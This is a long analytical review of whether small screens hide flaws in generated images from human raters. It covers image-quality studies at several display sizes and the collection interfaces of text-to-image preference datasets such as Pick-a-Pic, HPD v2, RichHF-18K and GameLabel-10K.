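People can find visible flaws when asked to look for them. Three people answered the questions in *SALART-VQA*, which ask whether an image has an obvious flaw, where it is and what is wrong. They got every answer right on the flawed images and were almost perfect on real photographs. They did this well partly because Zhang, Sun and colleagues had included an image only when three reviewers agreed about its flaw. Still, the questions led people to these flaws every time, whereas asking them to pick the nicer image might not.

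Finding all the flaws in an image is hard, even for trained annotators. Xiao and colleagues' annotators were told to inspect each image meticulously, but three of them still checked it in turn, in case the others had missed something. Annotation for *LEGION* took about 2,880 hours for 12,236 images, or about 14 minutes of work per image, including drawing outlines. A rater who spends about four seconds on a pair of images, as Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen's volunteers did, would miss many of the flaws in these datasets even on a full-size monitor.

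Asking raters a direct question can separate the two causes. If they can count the fingers on the left hand in the small copy, the display is adequate, and any neglect of the hand in their choices reflects inattention or indifference. If they can count the fingers only in the full-size image, the display is the cause. By the estimates above, the display is the more likely cause for letters below about 16 pixels, fine texture, and the hands of people who fill a quarter of the frame or less. Inattention or indifference is the more likely cause when raters overlook a six-fingered hand in a portrait, even on a phone.

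## Whether display size changes the scores people give

If a smaller display hides a flaw, the score changes only if raters would have marked the image down for that flaw. Testing this requires showing people the same images at several sizes and comparing the scores. Researchers have done this for photographs. For generated images, the closest experiment varied the size but asked people only whether a face was real or fake.

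### The same photographs at three sizes

Wiedemann and colleagues took 420 photographs, half from Flickr and half from Pixabay. They used Pixabay, where most pictures are high-resolution, to get more good images. They cropped all the photographs to the same shape and downsampled each to 2048 by 1536, 1024 by 768 and 512 by 384 pixels. Their rating page showed each image pixel as one screen pixel, so the smaller versions also looked smaller. On a monitor with 96 pixels per inch, the smallest would be about 135 mm wide. The largest was too wide for a 1920-pixel screen, so people with such screens had to pan across it.

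Eighteen freelancers with a background in photography or graphic design rated the photographs. They first passed tests of their ability to spot defects and trained on 50 images, repeating any score outside an accepted range. Wiedemann and colleagues did not allow phones and told the raters to judge quality independently of size. Each rater scored every photograph twice at every size on a slider from 1 to 100, for a total of 45,360 ratings.

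The scores differed between every pair of sizes (p < 0.005 on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired scores shift consistently in one direction). Photographs of medium quality scored higher when displayed small. Bad ones seemed to look bad at any size, though the collection had few of them.

Hosu, Agnolucci and colleagues (2025) later calculated how large the shift was in *Image Intrinsic Scale Assessment*. They excluded photographs that scored 85 or more out of 100 at the larger size, since these have little room to improve. For the rest, they report that scores rose by an average of 3.8 points when the width was halved and 7.6 points when it was quartered. However, they also divide the change in size by the change in score and get 6.6 and 19.7, which is correct only if the two gains are swapped. One of the two passages must contain an error, but either way the average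 gains were about 4 and 8 points. The margin of error on a single photograph's average score was about 4.6 points, so the smaller gain is clear only across many photographs.

The raters also agreed with each other more at the larger sizes. Wiedemann and colleagues think this is because the best and worst photographs differ more in quality when they are large. This is what the distortion view predicts.

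### Why both sides can cite the same correlations

The rank correlation between the average scores was 0.97 for sizes in a ratio of 2:1 and 0.93 for a ratio of 4:1. The photographs therefore stayed in nearly the same order, which gives some support to the view that display size is a minor factor. But Wiedemann and colleagues had picked photographs that covered a wide range of quality, so the correlation is little evidence of whether two images from one prompt would keep their order, since they may be much closer in quality.

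A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that the scores at both sizes follow bell curves, and let g be the gap between two photographs at the larger size, in standard deviations of the scores. Then:

chance that the order reverses = Φ(−r × g ÷ √(2(1 − r²)))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The ordinary correlation r that corresponds to the rank correlation is 0.973 for the 2:1 ratio and 0.936 for the 4:1 ratio.

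| Gap at the larger size (standard deviations) | Reversed at half the width | Reversed at a quarter of the width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 43% |

On the same assumptions, about 7% of randomly chosen pairs would change order at half the width and about 11% at a quarter. For nearly equal pairs, the chance approaches 50%. Raters would sometimes reverse a close pair even if they scored it twice at the same size, so the table gives an upper limit on the effect of display size. The bell curves are only an approximation because the scores in this collection bunch towards the top.

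A narrow range of quality lowers a rank correlation, as these photographs show. Wiedemann and colleagues built a program to predict people's scores. At the smallest size, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the real scores for the Flickr photographs but only 0.41 for the Pixabay ones. They attribute the low correlations on the Pixabay half to its concentration of good images. The program had also trained only on Flickr photographs, which may explain part of the drop.

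Adjusting the scores afterwards would not solve the problem. Wiedemann and colleagues fitted curves that convert scores from an older dataset, collected at 1024 by 768 pixels, into scores for each of their three sizes. On 70 held-out photographs, the curves reduced the average error by 12.8%. But such a curve gives two images with equal scores the same correction, even if one has a flaw the raters could not see.

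### The size at which a photograph looks best

Shrinking a photograph can hide its noise, but it eventually removes detail that people want to see. Hosu and colleagues set out to find the point between the two. They define an image's intrinsic scale as the largest scale at which it shows its highest perceived quality:

intrinsic scale = the largest s between 0.05 and 1 for which Q(s) is at its maximum

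Here s is the displayed width as a fraction of the native width, and Q(s) is the perceived quality at that scale. With one image pixel per screen pixel, as in this study, s is 1 divided by the reduction factor. Quality may barely change between neighbouring sizes, and the definition uses the largest of the best sizes because the largest keeps the most detail.

Ten freelancers with a background in the visual arts judged 785 photographs, all at least 2048 pixels wide. Each photograph first appeared at full size, and the rater shrank it with a slider until it stopped looking better. Each rater did this twice per photograph, a few days apart, which gave 20 chosen sizes for each photograph. Hosu and colleagues combined these with a geometric mean, so that going from full size to half counts as much as going from half to a quarter.

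The average intrinsic scale was 0.347, which means a photograph 4,000 pixels wide would look best at about 1,400 pixels. The averages for individual photographs ranged from 0.060 to 0.811, so none was rated best at full size. However, the method makes that result likely. Raters couldn't choose a scale above 1, so a single rater choosing a lower one was enough to bring a photograph's average below 1. Asking people to shrink pictures probably also encourages them to shrink them a little.

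Better photographs also looked best at larger sizes. Among the images that already had quality scores from an earlier dataset, almost all of the highest-scoring ones had an intrinsic width of more than 1024 pixels.

Hosu and colleagues assume that as an image shrinks, its quality either rises to a single peak and then falls, or only rises or only falls. They checked this against scores that Wiedemann and colleagues had collected at three sizes, and 378 of the 420 photographs (90%) fit. This supports the assumption less than it seems to, because random scores would fit 67% of the time. Three scores can fall in six orders, and only the two in which the middle size scores lowest break the rule. Studies of viewing distance, which Hosu and colleagues also cite, give better support. In one, people judged images from seven distances. Their scores generally rose as they moved back and defects became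 harder to see, then fell once they could no longer make out the detail.

The figure of 0.347 should not be applied to generated images. Large camera files often contain more pixels than the lens and sensor can fill with real detail, so shrinking them removes little detail. A generated image 1024 pixels wide may have fewer excess pixels and so lose more detail when shrunk.

### Ratings from uncontrolled screens

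Ghadiyaram and Bovik found that neither device nor viewing distance had much effect on the ratings in their online study, but their comparisons were probably too small to detect shifts like those above. To compare devices, they took raters in their twenties who reported sitting 15 to 30 inches from the screen and grouped them by the kind of device they said they used. For distance, they compared desktop users in their thirties who sat closer than 15 inches with those who sat 15 to 30 inches away. Both comparisons used five photographs, and they did not ask raters about screen resolution.

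Each photograph in the study had about 175 ratings in total, so these subgroups must have been fairly small. Different people's ratings of the same photograph had an average standard deviation of 19.3 points on the 100-point scale. If each group had 30 people, which is my guess, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be:

1.96 × 19.3 × √(2 ÷ 30) ≈ 9.8 points

A real difference of 4 or even 8 points would therefore usually have looked like chance. The result is compatible both with no effect and with the effect Wiedemann and colleagues measured.

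The study offers better evidence that uncontrolled screens need not distort an overall ranking. Ghadiyaram and Bovik included five images that already had laboratory scores. The average online scores had a rank correlation of 0.985 with the laboratory scores and differed from them by 4.65 points on average. But five images that differ clearly in quality are easy to rank, so this is weak evidence about images of similar quality.

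### Generated faces at three sizes

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same generated images at several sizes and asked them to rate them or choose between them. Rating studies tend to use a single viewing condition. For *Exploring the Naturalness of AI-Generated Images* (2023), 30 people judged 6,049 images on a 27-inch monitor from about 70 cm. For *AIGCIQA2023* (2023), 28 students viewed images on an iMac from about 60 cm. Keeping the display constant makes the scores comparable with one another, but it leaves the effect of a smaller display unmeasured.

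The experiment closest to this question tested whether people can recognise generated images. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020), in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, asked 496 people to judge whether each of 18 portraits was real. The portraits were either photographs or images from StyleGAN, an early generator of realistic faces. Each person saw three of each kind at each of three sizes, with the images and their order chosen at random.

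| Displayed width (pixels) | Generated faces recognised as fake | Photographs recognised as real |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 (native size) | 76.5% | 78.0% |
| 512 | 65.5% | 75.0% |
| 256 | 54.0% | 71.6% |

People recognised the photographs correctly less often when they were shown small, so the small versions must have given them less information to judge by. If people had only become readier to accept small pictures as real, they would have been right about the photographs more often. Hulzebosch and colleagues think details and artefacts were harder to see. This fits what participants said afterwards about what they had relied on, as 40% mentioned blur, 27% artefacts and only 2% colour.

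Across all the portraits, accuracy fell by 14.4 percentage points between the largest and the smallest size. In Kim and Kim's experiment, phone users were only 3.65 points less accurate than PC users. The two studies used different faces and participants, but the contrast makes sense because a phone does not necessarily hide much detail, so device type is a poor substitute for image size.

The experiment could underestimate the effect of display size. Participants used their own devices and the browser resized the images, so high-density screens may have kept more detail than the widths in the table suggest. Hulzebosch and colleagues also used only close-up faces, which keep their detail longest as images shrink. However, they had removed images with very obvious flaws, such as large blobs, which people might have noticed at any size. Including those images would probably have made the decline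 less steep.

*How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide for the public, compares a generated portrait of Joe Biden with one that blends his face with Donald Trump's. At an eighth of the original resolution, the features that distinguish them are hard to see, and the two portraits look much more like the same person.

As in Kim and Kim's experiment, the drop in detection does not show that people's preferences changed. Hulzebosch and colleagues also counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so the small display did not necessarily fool everyone outside the 54%. The experiment shows that shrinking generated images hides flaws people would otherwise use to detect them, but it does not measure how many points those flaws would have lowered the ratings.

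### From blur and noise to malformed hands

The photographs in the rating studies had camera and compression defects, such as blur, grain and blocky patterns from heavy compression. None of the studies tested the kind of error an image generator makes, such as a hand with six fingers. Hosu and colleagues removed every photograph with an identifiable person, for privacy. They note that the intrinsic scale depends mostly on low-level defects like blur and noise, and much less on what the picture shows or how attractive it is.

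I expect the results to apply fairly well to smeared texture, grain and soft edges in generated images, because downsampling hides these flaws much as it hides camera blur and noise. For a mediocre image, a gain of 4 to 8 points is therefore a reasonable first guess if raters are judging technical quality.

Noise fades gradually as an image shrinks, so many scores change a little, but a malformed object can affect scores more abruptly. People can count a sixth finger until the gaps between the fingers close up, so an image may keep its low score through several reductions and then regain most of the points it lost because of the hand.

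This makes average shifts a poor guide. Suppose halving the width hides a bad hand in one of every ten images, and those images each gain 20 points while the rest keep their scores. The average gain is only 2 points, about half the smaller gain in the photograph study, and the rank correlation might stay high. But each affected image can now outscore an image that scored up to 20 points higher at full size.

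It is unknown whether a malformed hand lowers an image's score by 20 points or by 2, but there is some evidence that small local errors can matter a great deal. *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation* (2025) covers programs that enlarge pictures by inventing plausible detail. It reports from a user study that localised errors in the invented detail could strongly influence which image people preferred, but gives no figure for the effect. A wrongly reconstructed patch in an enlarged photograph is not quite the same as a malformed hand, but it is a closer match than grain.

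The photograph study also differs from ordinary preference collection in image size and in who did the rating. Its smallest images were about 135 mm wide on an ordinary monitor, nearly five times the width of each picture in the earlier example of two images side by side on a phone. Phones could therefore hide more defects than the study's smallest images did. But its raters were professionals whose task was to judge defects. People who are only picking the image they prefer may care less about a bad hand even when they see it. If so, hiding it would change fewer of their choices.

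## How the main preference datasets displayed their images

Whether raters could see fine artefacts depends on the interface they used, which the papers on the main preference datasets say little about. Laboratory studies of image ratings routinely report the monitor and the viewing distance. The dataset papers describe the prompts, generators and raters at length, but none of their accounts of how the votes were collected gives the width at which the images appeared or mentions zooming. Most do give the number of images on the screen, and a few give the device or the time raters took, which helps to narrow down what raters could have seen.

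### Picks from a chat channel

For *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) downloaded the history of a channel on Discord, a messaging service, instead of asking people to rate images. Users of the channel sent prompts to an image-generating bot, which replied with several images. The user sent a favourite back with the prompt, and the bot returned refined versions. The researchers searched the log for this pattern and labelled each image a user had sent back as the preferred one. Their dataset, which they used to train the reward model HPS (Human Preference Score), contains 25,205 choices by 2,659 users. For 94% of the prompts, the user chose from four images.

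Chat programs usually shrink pictures to fit the column of messages. As an invented example, suppose the bot posts the four images as a two-by-two grid, which the program shows 400 CSS pixels wide. Each image is then 200 pixels wide. On a monitor with a device pixel ratio of 1, a 512-pixel file has a reduction factor of about 2.6 and a 1024-pixel file a factor of 5.1. A letter 20 pixels high in the larger file gets only four rows of device pixels, and an E needs five. In practice, the bot may have posted the images separately, and users may have clicked on them to see them in full. A chat log doesn't record which pictures people enlarged, so nobody can work out the display size from their choices.

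The task also gave users a reason to tolerate small flaws. Someone who sends an image back for refinement is choosing a starting point, and may expect the bot to repair a bad hand but not a dull composition. Some users who chose a flawed image may therefore have noticed the flaw and accepted it. Larger flaws probably did affect choices, since Wu, Sun and colleagues write that users usually have to sort through the results to avoid awkward limbs and facial expressions.

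Newer datasets still include choices from Discord. For *HPSv3*, a paper on a later reward model, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected 331,955 images that people had made with the generator Midjourney. Each prompt again came with four images, and the researchers used people's Discord selections as labels.

### Two images in a web app

Kirstain and colleagues built a web app for Pick-a-Pic in which a user writes a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the user chooses again. They recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit and describe no restriction on devices, so the votes probably come from a mixture of phones, laptops and monitors. They also describe no record of which screen was used for each vote.

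Because the winner stays on the screen, users have more time to find flaws in it than in the newcomer. The extra time helps only with flaws that are visible on the display. The app's operators banned users who judged unreasonably fast, so they must have recorded timing in some form, but they don't report any times.

In a pilot, Kirstain and colleagues compared three layouts: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The third gave the best agreement between raters and the most engagement. The pilot did not test the effect of image size, although two images can each take up more of the screen than four. The third layout had fewer images than the four-image layout and also allowed ties, and either change could explain the result. Comparing the two layouts without ties would isolate the number of images, but they do not say which of those did better, and they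 give no figures for any of the three. Agreement is also hard to compare between layouts because two people who choose at random agree half the time with two images and a quarter of the time with four.

Allowing ties may be useful on a small display, however many images are shown. If two images differ only in a flaw the rater cannot see, a tie is an accurate answer, and PickScore's training formula counts it as half a vote for each image. A rater who has to choose will decide by chance or by a slight difference in colour.

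### Longer tasks for paid annotators

Paid annotators usually did more than pick a favourite. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), they first rated each image separately on seven-point scales for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, and ticked boxes for problems such as misshapen bodies. They then ranked the prompt's four to nine images by dragging them into five slots that held at most two images each.

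Nine images on one screen must be fairly small unless the annotator scrolls, but the system rejected any ranking that contradicted the earlier ratings. If an annotator marked an image down for a bad hand while viewing it alone, that still counted in the ranking, even if the annotator could no longer make out the hand. This check does not help when images received equal ratings, because annotators could order those by whatever the small copies showed, or when an image was already too small during the rating. The written guidelines mostly illustrate poor fidelity with large flaws, such as a Spider-Man with more than two legs or a unicorn with several horns, which annotators could see at almost any size.

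*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes HPD v2, the successor to the Discord dataset. The researchers hired 50 people to rank images and seven to check their work. Each training task contained four images, and each test task contained nine or ten. Unusually, the paper gives native sizes for most of the generators. Stable Diffusion and CogView2, which supplied most of the images, produced files 512 pixels wide, and a few older generators produced files half that width.

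These sizes allow a rough estimate of the reduction. If an annotation page on an ordinary monitor with a device pixel ratio of 1 has 900 pixels of usable height, four images in a two-by-two grid can each be 450 pixels wide, which reduces a 512-pixel file by a factor of 1.1. Nine images in a three-by-three grid can each be 300 pixels wide, a factor of 1.7. For 1024-pixel files, the factors would be 2.3 and 3.4.

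The training images may therefore have lost little detail on the annotators' screens, but they contained less detail to begin with. By the earlier rule of thumb, a person who fills half the height of a 512-pixel image has fingers about 3.2 pixels apart. The same annotation page could hide many more flaws in the larger images that generators produce today.

Wu, Hao and colleagues do not report how long each ranking took, but their collection dates allow a loose upper limit to be estimated. They gathered about 111,500 rankings between 15 March and 3 June 2023. If the 50 annotators shared the work equally and worked eight hours every weekday, they had about 12 minutes for each group of images. That is long enough to inspect every hand in four images, but many of the staff worked part time, and the rankings may have taken far less time.

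Ma and colleagues returned to pairs for the part of their dataset that paid annotators labelled. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair on aesthetics, match with the prompt and overall coherence, and only pairs with strong agreement were used in training. (The paper describes the threshold as 90% agreement in one place and as a confidence level above 95% in another.)

This filter changes how a small display affects the data. Suppose the malformed hand in the earlier example of images A and B lowers A's score by 3.0 on the scale used there. If every rater notices it, B gets about 92% of the votes, and the pair passes a 90% threshold. If only 20% notice, the vote is almost even and the filter discards the pair. The reward model then loses a useful example about hands but isn't trained on a wrong label. A strict agreement threshold would still let a wrong label through if nobody could see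 the hand and A's light was good enough to win nearly every vote.

*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes RichHF-18K, the dataset whose annotators looked at images most closely. A web page showed a single image on the left and its prompt on the right. Annotators clicked on every flawed spot, marked the words that the image failed to match and gave four scores. The team trained 27 annotators and had three of them examine each of about 18,000 images. The work took around 3,000 hours, or roughly 200 seconds per annotator per image.

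The 18,000 images came from Pick-a-Pic, so people had already voted on many of them in pairs. Liang and colleagues found in their own evaluations that only about 10% of Pick-a-Pic's images had no artefacts or implausible content. If flaws occur independently in the two images of a pair, about 99% of pairs include at least one flawed image, so nearly every voter had a flaw to notice or miss. Many of these flaws must have been large, though.

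By contrast, Xu and colleagues' annotators ticked the box for body problems on about 21% of images, averaged over prompt categories. This difference can't be attributed to the display, because the images came from different collections, many of Xu and colleagues' images showed no bodies, and the RichHF-18K team also counted distorted objects, garbled text and blur.

The RichHF-18K annotators tended to mark more faces and hands than necessary, and the team repeatedly asked them to be less fussy. Evidently, people pay plenty of attention to hands when they examine one image for minutes with instructions to find flaws. Their marks are fairly coarse, though, because each click represents a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. If a person fills the frame from head to foot, that disc is about twice as wide as their hand, so a mark can show which hand is bad but not which finger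 is extra.

### Pairs on a phone

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen used an annotation system from the company Rapidata, which distributed the tasks through mobile apps. The question appeared at the top of the screen with the two images below it. Three of the four generators produced files of 1024 by 1024 pixels, and the researchers report only that Midjourney's images were square. These details make the study the best documented of the phone-based ones, but how much the images were shrunk still depends on how the app arranged the pair.

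On the earlier phone, which is 360 CSS pixels wide, the factor is about 1.9 if the two images are side by side, but only 0.95 if they are stacked at full width. At 40 cm, a 20-pixel letter would span about 5 arcminutes in the side-by-side layout, which a rater with 20/20 vision could just read, and about 10 arcminutes in the stacked layout, which the same rater would read easily.

The app also discouraged very quick answers by making anyone who responded faster than a minimum time wait five seconds before continuing. That minimum cannot have been long, because volunteers averaged about four seconds per pair in sessions of three. The RichHF-18K annotators spent about 50 times as long on one image as these volunteers spent on a pair, but they had far more to do.

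Of these papers, only *GameLabel-10K* (Zhou, 2024) reports that display size made it hard for raters to see malformed bodies. Zhou added a labelling task to Armchair Commander, a mobile strategy game. Players could label five pairs of images instead of watching an advertisement, and received in-game currency if they did well. Zhou also tried showing four images at once, but many players used phones and had trouble making out details such as warped hands or limbs on the small screen, so he settled on two.

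This observation deserves considerable weight because it concerns generated images, ordinary raters and the flaws at issue, and comes from someone with no apparent stake in the question of display size. Because the players couldn't see the images well enough, Zhou gave up the extra comparisons that come from showing four images instead of two. Picking the best of four yields three comparisons, since the winner beats each of the others, whereas a choice between two yields one.

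Zhou's report also fits the optical estimates. He does not state the image size, but if the images were 1024 pixels wide and showed a person half as tall as the frame, the fingers would be about 3.4 device pixels and 1.6 arcminutes apart in a two-by-two grid on the same phone. The limits for bold stripes are 2 device pixels and 1.3 arcminutes, so low-contrast fingers would be very hard to tell apart. Showing one image at the full width of the phone would double both finger spacings.

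Zhou's account is a designer's report, not a measurement. He mentions the problem in a single sentence, after what seems to have been a brief trial. He does not say how many players had trouble, how large the images were, or whether he learned of it from complaints, wrong answers or his own testing. He also does not report how well players saw hands after he switched to two images. If the game placed the two images side by side on an upright phone, each would have been no wider than in a two-by-two grid. Showing four images also divides the player's attention, which could make a warped hand easier to miss at any size.

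Unlike Kirstain and colleagues, Zhou decided against a tie option because some of his players chose it by default, even when one image was clearly better. His players wanted currency, which gave them a reason to finish quickly, whereas Kirstain's users had a reason to care about the answer because they had written their own prompts. A tie option may therefore help on a small display only if raters are willing to look closely at the images.

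### Quality checks that a small display would not fail

All the teams that recruited raters tried to screen out careless ones, but most of their checks would not detect a display that was too small. Zhou mixed in pairs where one image came from a different prompt. A player can pass that test even when the images are very small, because it only requires recognising the subject. The players' rewards depended on these pairs, so they earned nothing for inspecting details such as hands. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen similarly used validation tasks with an obvious answer.

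Ma and colleagues set a harder test, based on 600 pairs that twenty professional artists had judged. To qualify, annotators had to match the artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. If fine artefacts decided four of the 20 pairs, an annotator could get all four wrong and still pass by matching the artists on the other 16. The test also wouldn't reveal missed artefacts if the artists themselves had judged small copies.

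High agreement between raters doesn't show that they saw the images at a large enough size, because people looking at the same small image can agree about its lighting and all miss a malformed hand. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for their dataset and 59.9% for HPD v2, and present the difference as a sign of better annotation. It may be, but the two datasets contain different images, and people agree more readily when one image is clearly better.

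### What can be known about display size

In the table, "not reported" means that the researchers do not give the value in their written account of how they collected the data. Screenshots or the code of the rating pages may still show some of these values. The table omits displayed width and zoom because every row would say "not reported".

| Dataset | Native width (pixels) | Images shown at once | Device | Time per judgement |
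|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Not reported | Usually 4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pick-a-Pic | Not reported | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| ImageReward | Not reported | 1, then 4–9 | Not reported | Not reported |
| HPD v2 | Mostly 512 | 4 (training), 9–10 (test) | Not reported | Not reported |
| RichHF-18K | Not reported | 1 | Not reported | About 200 seconds per image (calculated) |
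| Rapidata's 2024 study | 1024 for three of four generators | 2 | Mobile apps | About 4 seconds per pair (calculated) |
| GameLabel-10K | Not reported | 2 | Often phones | Not reported |
| HPDv3 (the *HPSv3* dataset) | Not reported | 2 (paid annotators), 4 (Midjourney) | Not reported | Not reported |

None of these accounts gives all three quantities in the formula for the reduction factor, so nobody can calculate how much detail reached the raters. For a 1024-pixel file, the layouts considered here give factors from about 1, for a pair stacked on a phone, to about 5, for a grid in a chat window. A 20-pixel letter would be easy to read on some of these displays and illegible on others.

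The number of images shown together doesn't reliably indicate the missing display width. Four 512-pixel images on a monitor may lose almost no resolution, while two 1024-pixel images side by side on a phone lose half their resolution in each direction. The datasets therefore can't be ranked by how many flaws their displays hid. The presence of native-size images in a published dataset also doesn't mean that raters saw them at that size.

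Some of the missing information may be recoverable. A team that kept the code of its rating page can look up the CSS width, and a screenshot from a known device can show the layout. The raters' screens and any zooming can be recovered only if the page logged them. This is no longer possible for GameLabel-10K, because Zhou stored an anonymous identifier for each player, the pairs they labelled and their results on the test pairs, but nothing about the screen. Sixteen of the 188 players made nearly half of the annotations, so the dataset depends heavily on what a few people could see on unrecorded devices.

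## Whether the collected preferences favour colour and composition over correct detail

If people choose images mainly for their colour and composition, a generator that makes attractive but flawed pictures should be chosen more often when people are asked which image they like than when they are asked which has fewer mistakes. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen asked phone users both questions about the same images, so display size is unlikely to explain a difference between the answers.

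### The same images under different questions

Each of the four generators made four images for each of 282 prompts. The researchers paired every image with those from the other three generators, which gave 27,072 pairs, and collected 26 votes per pair for each question. The table shows the resulting Bradley–Terry scores. They add up to 100 for each question, so four equally matched generators would each score 25.

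| Generator | Which image do you prefer? | Which is more plausible and has fewer odd things? | Which better reflects the caption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 | 29.86 | 29.61 | 27.36 |
| DALL-E 3 | 24.17 | 22.92 | 26.76 |
| Midjourney 5.2 | 23.98 | 23.37 | 24.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 21.99 | 24.09 | 21.40 |

DALL-E 3 fell from second on preference to last on plausibility. At face value, people liked its images for something other than their correctness.

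Nearly all of the small change between the two questions involves Stable Diffusion. Its expected share of the votes against DALL-E 3 was 3.6 percentage points higher on plausibility. Among the other three generators, no pair's expected result changed by more than 1.1 points. Flux.1 won comfortably on both questions.

The error that spoiled Stable Diffusion's images for 19 prompts could therefore matter a good deal. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen estimate that it affected about 1.5% of comparisons. If it spoiled all four images for each of those prompts, it affected 3.4% of all comparisons and 6.7% of those involving Stable Diffusion.

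They describe the spoiled images as bland or senseless. A bland picture will rarely win on preference, but it may contain nothing odd, so it could do much better on plausibility. Suppose the spoiled images lost every preference vote and won half the plausibility votes. On the remaining prompts, Stable Diffusion's share against DALL-E 3 would then be 51.1% on preference and 51.3% on plausibility, leaving almost no gap between the questions. If the spoiled images instead lost every vote on both questions, the gap would be 3.9 points, slightly more than the published 3.6. Rapidata could settle whether the spoiled images caused the published gap by recalculating the scores without the 19 prompts.

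DALL-E 3's low plausibility score may also have little to do with malformed detail. Some of the prompts describe impossible things, such as "a pizza cooking an oven". According to Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, most of the generators did not reproduce the odd wording, but DALL-E 3 showed the pizza doing the cooking. People answering the plausibility question did not see the prompt, so they had good reason to rate such a picture low. DALL-E 3's good score for matching the caption fits this explanation.

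The plausibility votes are evidence that small screens didn't hide every difference in correctness. If phones had hidden them all, and style had no influence on the answers, every generator would have scored close to 25. Instead, Flux.1's scores imply that it would get 56% of the plausibility votes against DALL-E 3. But raters may have been reacting to large flaws, such as a third arm, or to an unrealistic style. It is unclear from the votes whether they also saw smaller flaws, such as fused fingers.

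Both researchers work for Rapidata, which sells this kind of voting, and their paper promotes its speed and scale, so they benefit if phone votes look informative. But they have no obvious stake in Stable Diffusion's rank on either question, and they reported the error themselves.

### Text judged alone and as part of the picture

Having people judge the flawed part of an image separately can also show how much the flaw matters. Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), in *TIQA*, did this for lettering. They wrote 30 prompts that call for a lot of text, such as an airport departures board with more than 30 rows, and had ten generators each make five images per prompt. They then made a copy of each of the 1,500 images with everything but the text areas replaced with white. In separate tasks, people rated the overall quality of the full image and the quality of the text in the copy, both on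 a scale from 0 to 5. At least 50 people rated each image in each task.

| What is compared | Rank correlation between overall and text scores |
|---|---|
| All 1,500 images | 0.78 |
| Average scores of the ten generators | 0.98 |
| Five images from one generator and one prompt | 0.51 on average |

The generators that drew better text almost always had better overall scores. Preference datasets, however, usually ask people to compare images from the same prompt, so the lowest figure in the table is the most relevant to them. If the scores follow bell curves, it can be converted into a result for pairs:

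chance that the image with better text also has the higher overall score = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

A rank correlation of 0.51 corresponds to an ordinary correlation r of about 0.53, which gives a 68% chance that the image with the better lettering also gets the higher overall score. The order is reversed in roughly one pair in three. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, because five images from one generator and prompt often differ little and even an average of 50 ratings has some error. In the others, something else in the picture outweighed the text.

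Koltsov and colleagues also found that every generator scored higher overall than for text, with averages across all images of 3.01 overall and 2.57 for text. They conclude that an image can look convincing while its text remains degraded.

The collected preferences may plausibly favour colour and composition over correct detail, but the 0.44-point difference between the overall and text ratings doesn't measure how much bad text raters tolerated. Koltsov and colleagues told people rating the text to look at it at normal size and then zoom in on the smaller writing. Their instructions for overall quality do not mention zooming, so the text raters may have seen flaws too small for the other group to see. They also had only the text to look at, and their task was to find faults in letters. The difference could come from display size, attention or a greater tolerance for bad text in an attractive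 picture. Repeating the overall ratings with an instruction to zoom in would show how much of it comes from size.

Koltsov and colleagues also told raters to take visible text flaws into account in their overall ratings, and reserved the top score for images in which all the text was perfectly readable. These ratings are not ordinary preferences, because someone picking a favourite gets no such reminder. Their conclusion that text is "a major driver of human preference" is therefore too broad. It may hold for posters and departures boards, but the study can't establish it for a street scene with one small sign.

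Even for text-heavy images, lettering may not fully explain the link between text quality and overall quality. Koltsov and colleagues used several programs to pick the best of each group of five images. Their own program, which analyses only the areas with text, raised the average text score by 0.36 points and the average overall score by 0.30. PaddleOCR, a program that reads text and gives a confidence score, raised the text score by almost as much (0.34), but the overall score by only 0.14. If better lettering alone had improved the overall scores, both programs should have raised them by similar amounts. The team's own program may also have selected for something that affects the entire image, such as sharpness.

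Koltsov and colleagues also told raters to ignore spelling and meaning, so the ratings leave out errors of that kind. To check that people could do this, they had generators write "world", "wrodl" and "wuzxh" and kept the images where the letters came out as intended. The three got similar ratings. A shop sign with well-drawn nonsense would therefore get a good text score.

### Different causes can produce the same votes

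In the earlier example, image A won 57% of votes despite its bad hand. Perhaps only one screen in five showed the hand clearly, or every screen did but only one rater in five looked at it, or every rater saw the flaw but hardly minded. Showing larger images would help only in the first case, and using more careful raters would help only in the second.

Nobody can separate these causes directly without an experiment on display size and preferences for generated images. But some studies have changed how people record flaws or how long they look, and the results give an idea of how much ratings could go wrong even on an adequate display.

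### One overall score or marked regions

In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues had six annotators judge the same images in different ways. All six had postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning. Three generators made the images from 30 prompts that often lead to flaws, including prompts for people, animals and vehicles. In one task, annotators scored each image from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from flaws. In another, they painted over the flawed areas, and the score was the share of the image's pixels they painted.

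The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Alpha was 0.39 for the overall scores and 0.82 for the painted areas. On 62% of the images, at least two annotators gave overall scores two or more points apart.

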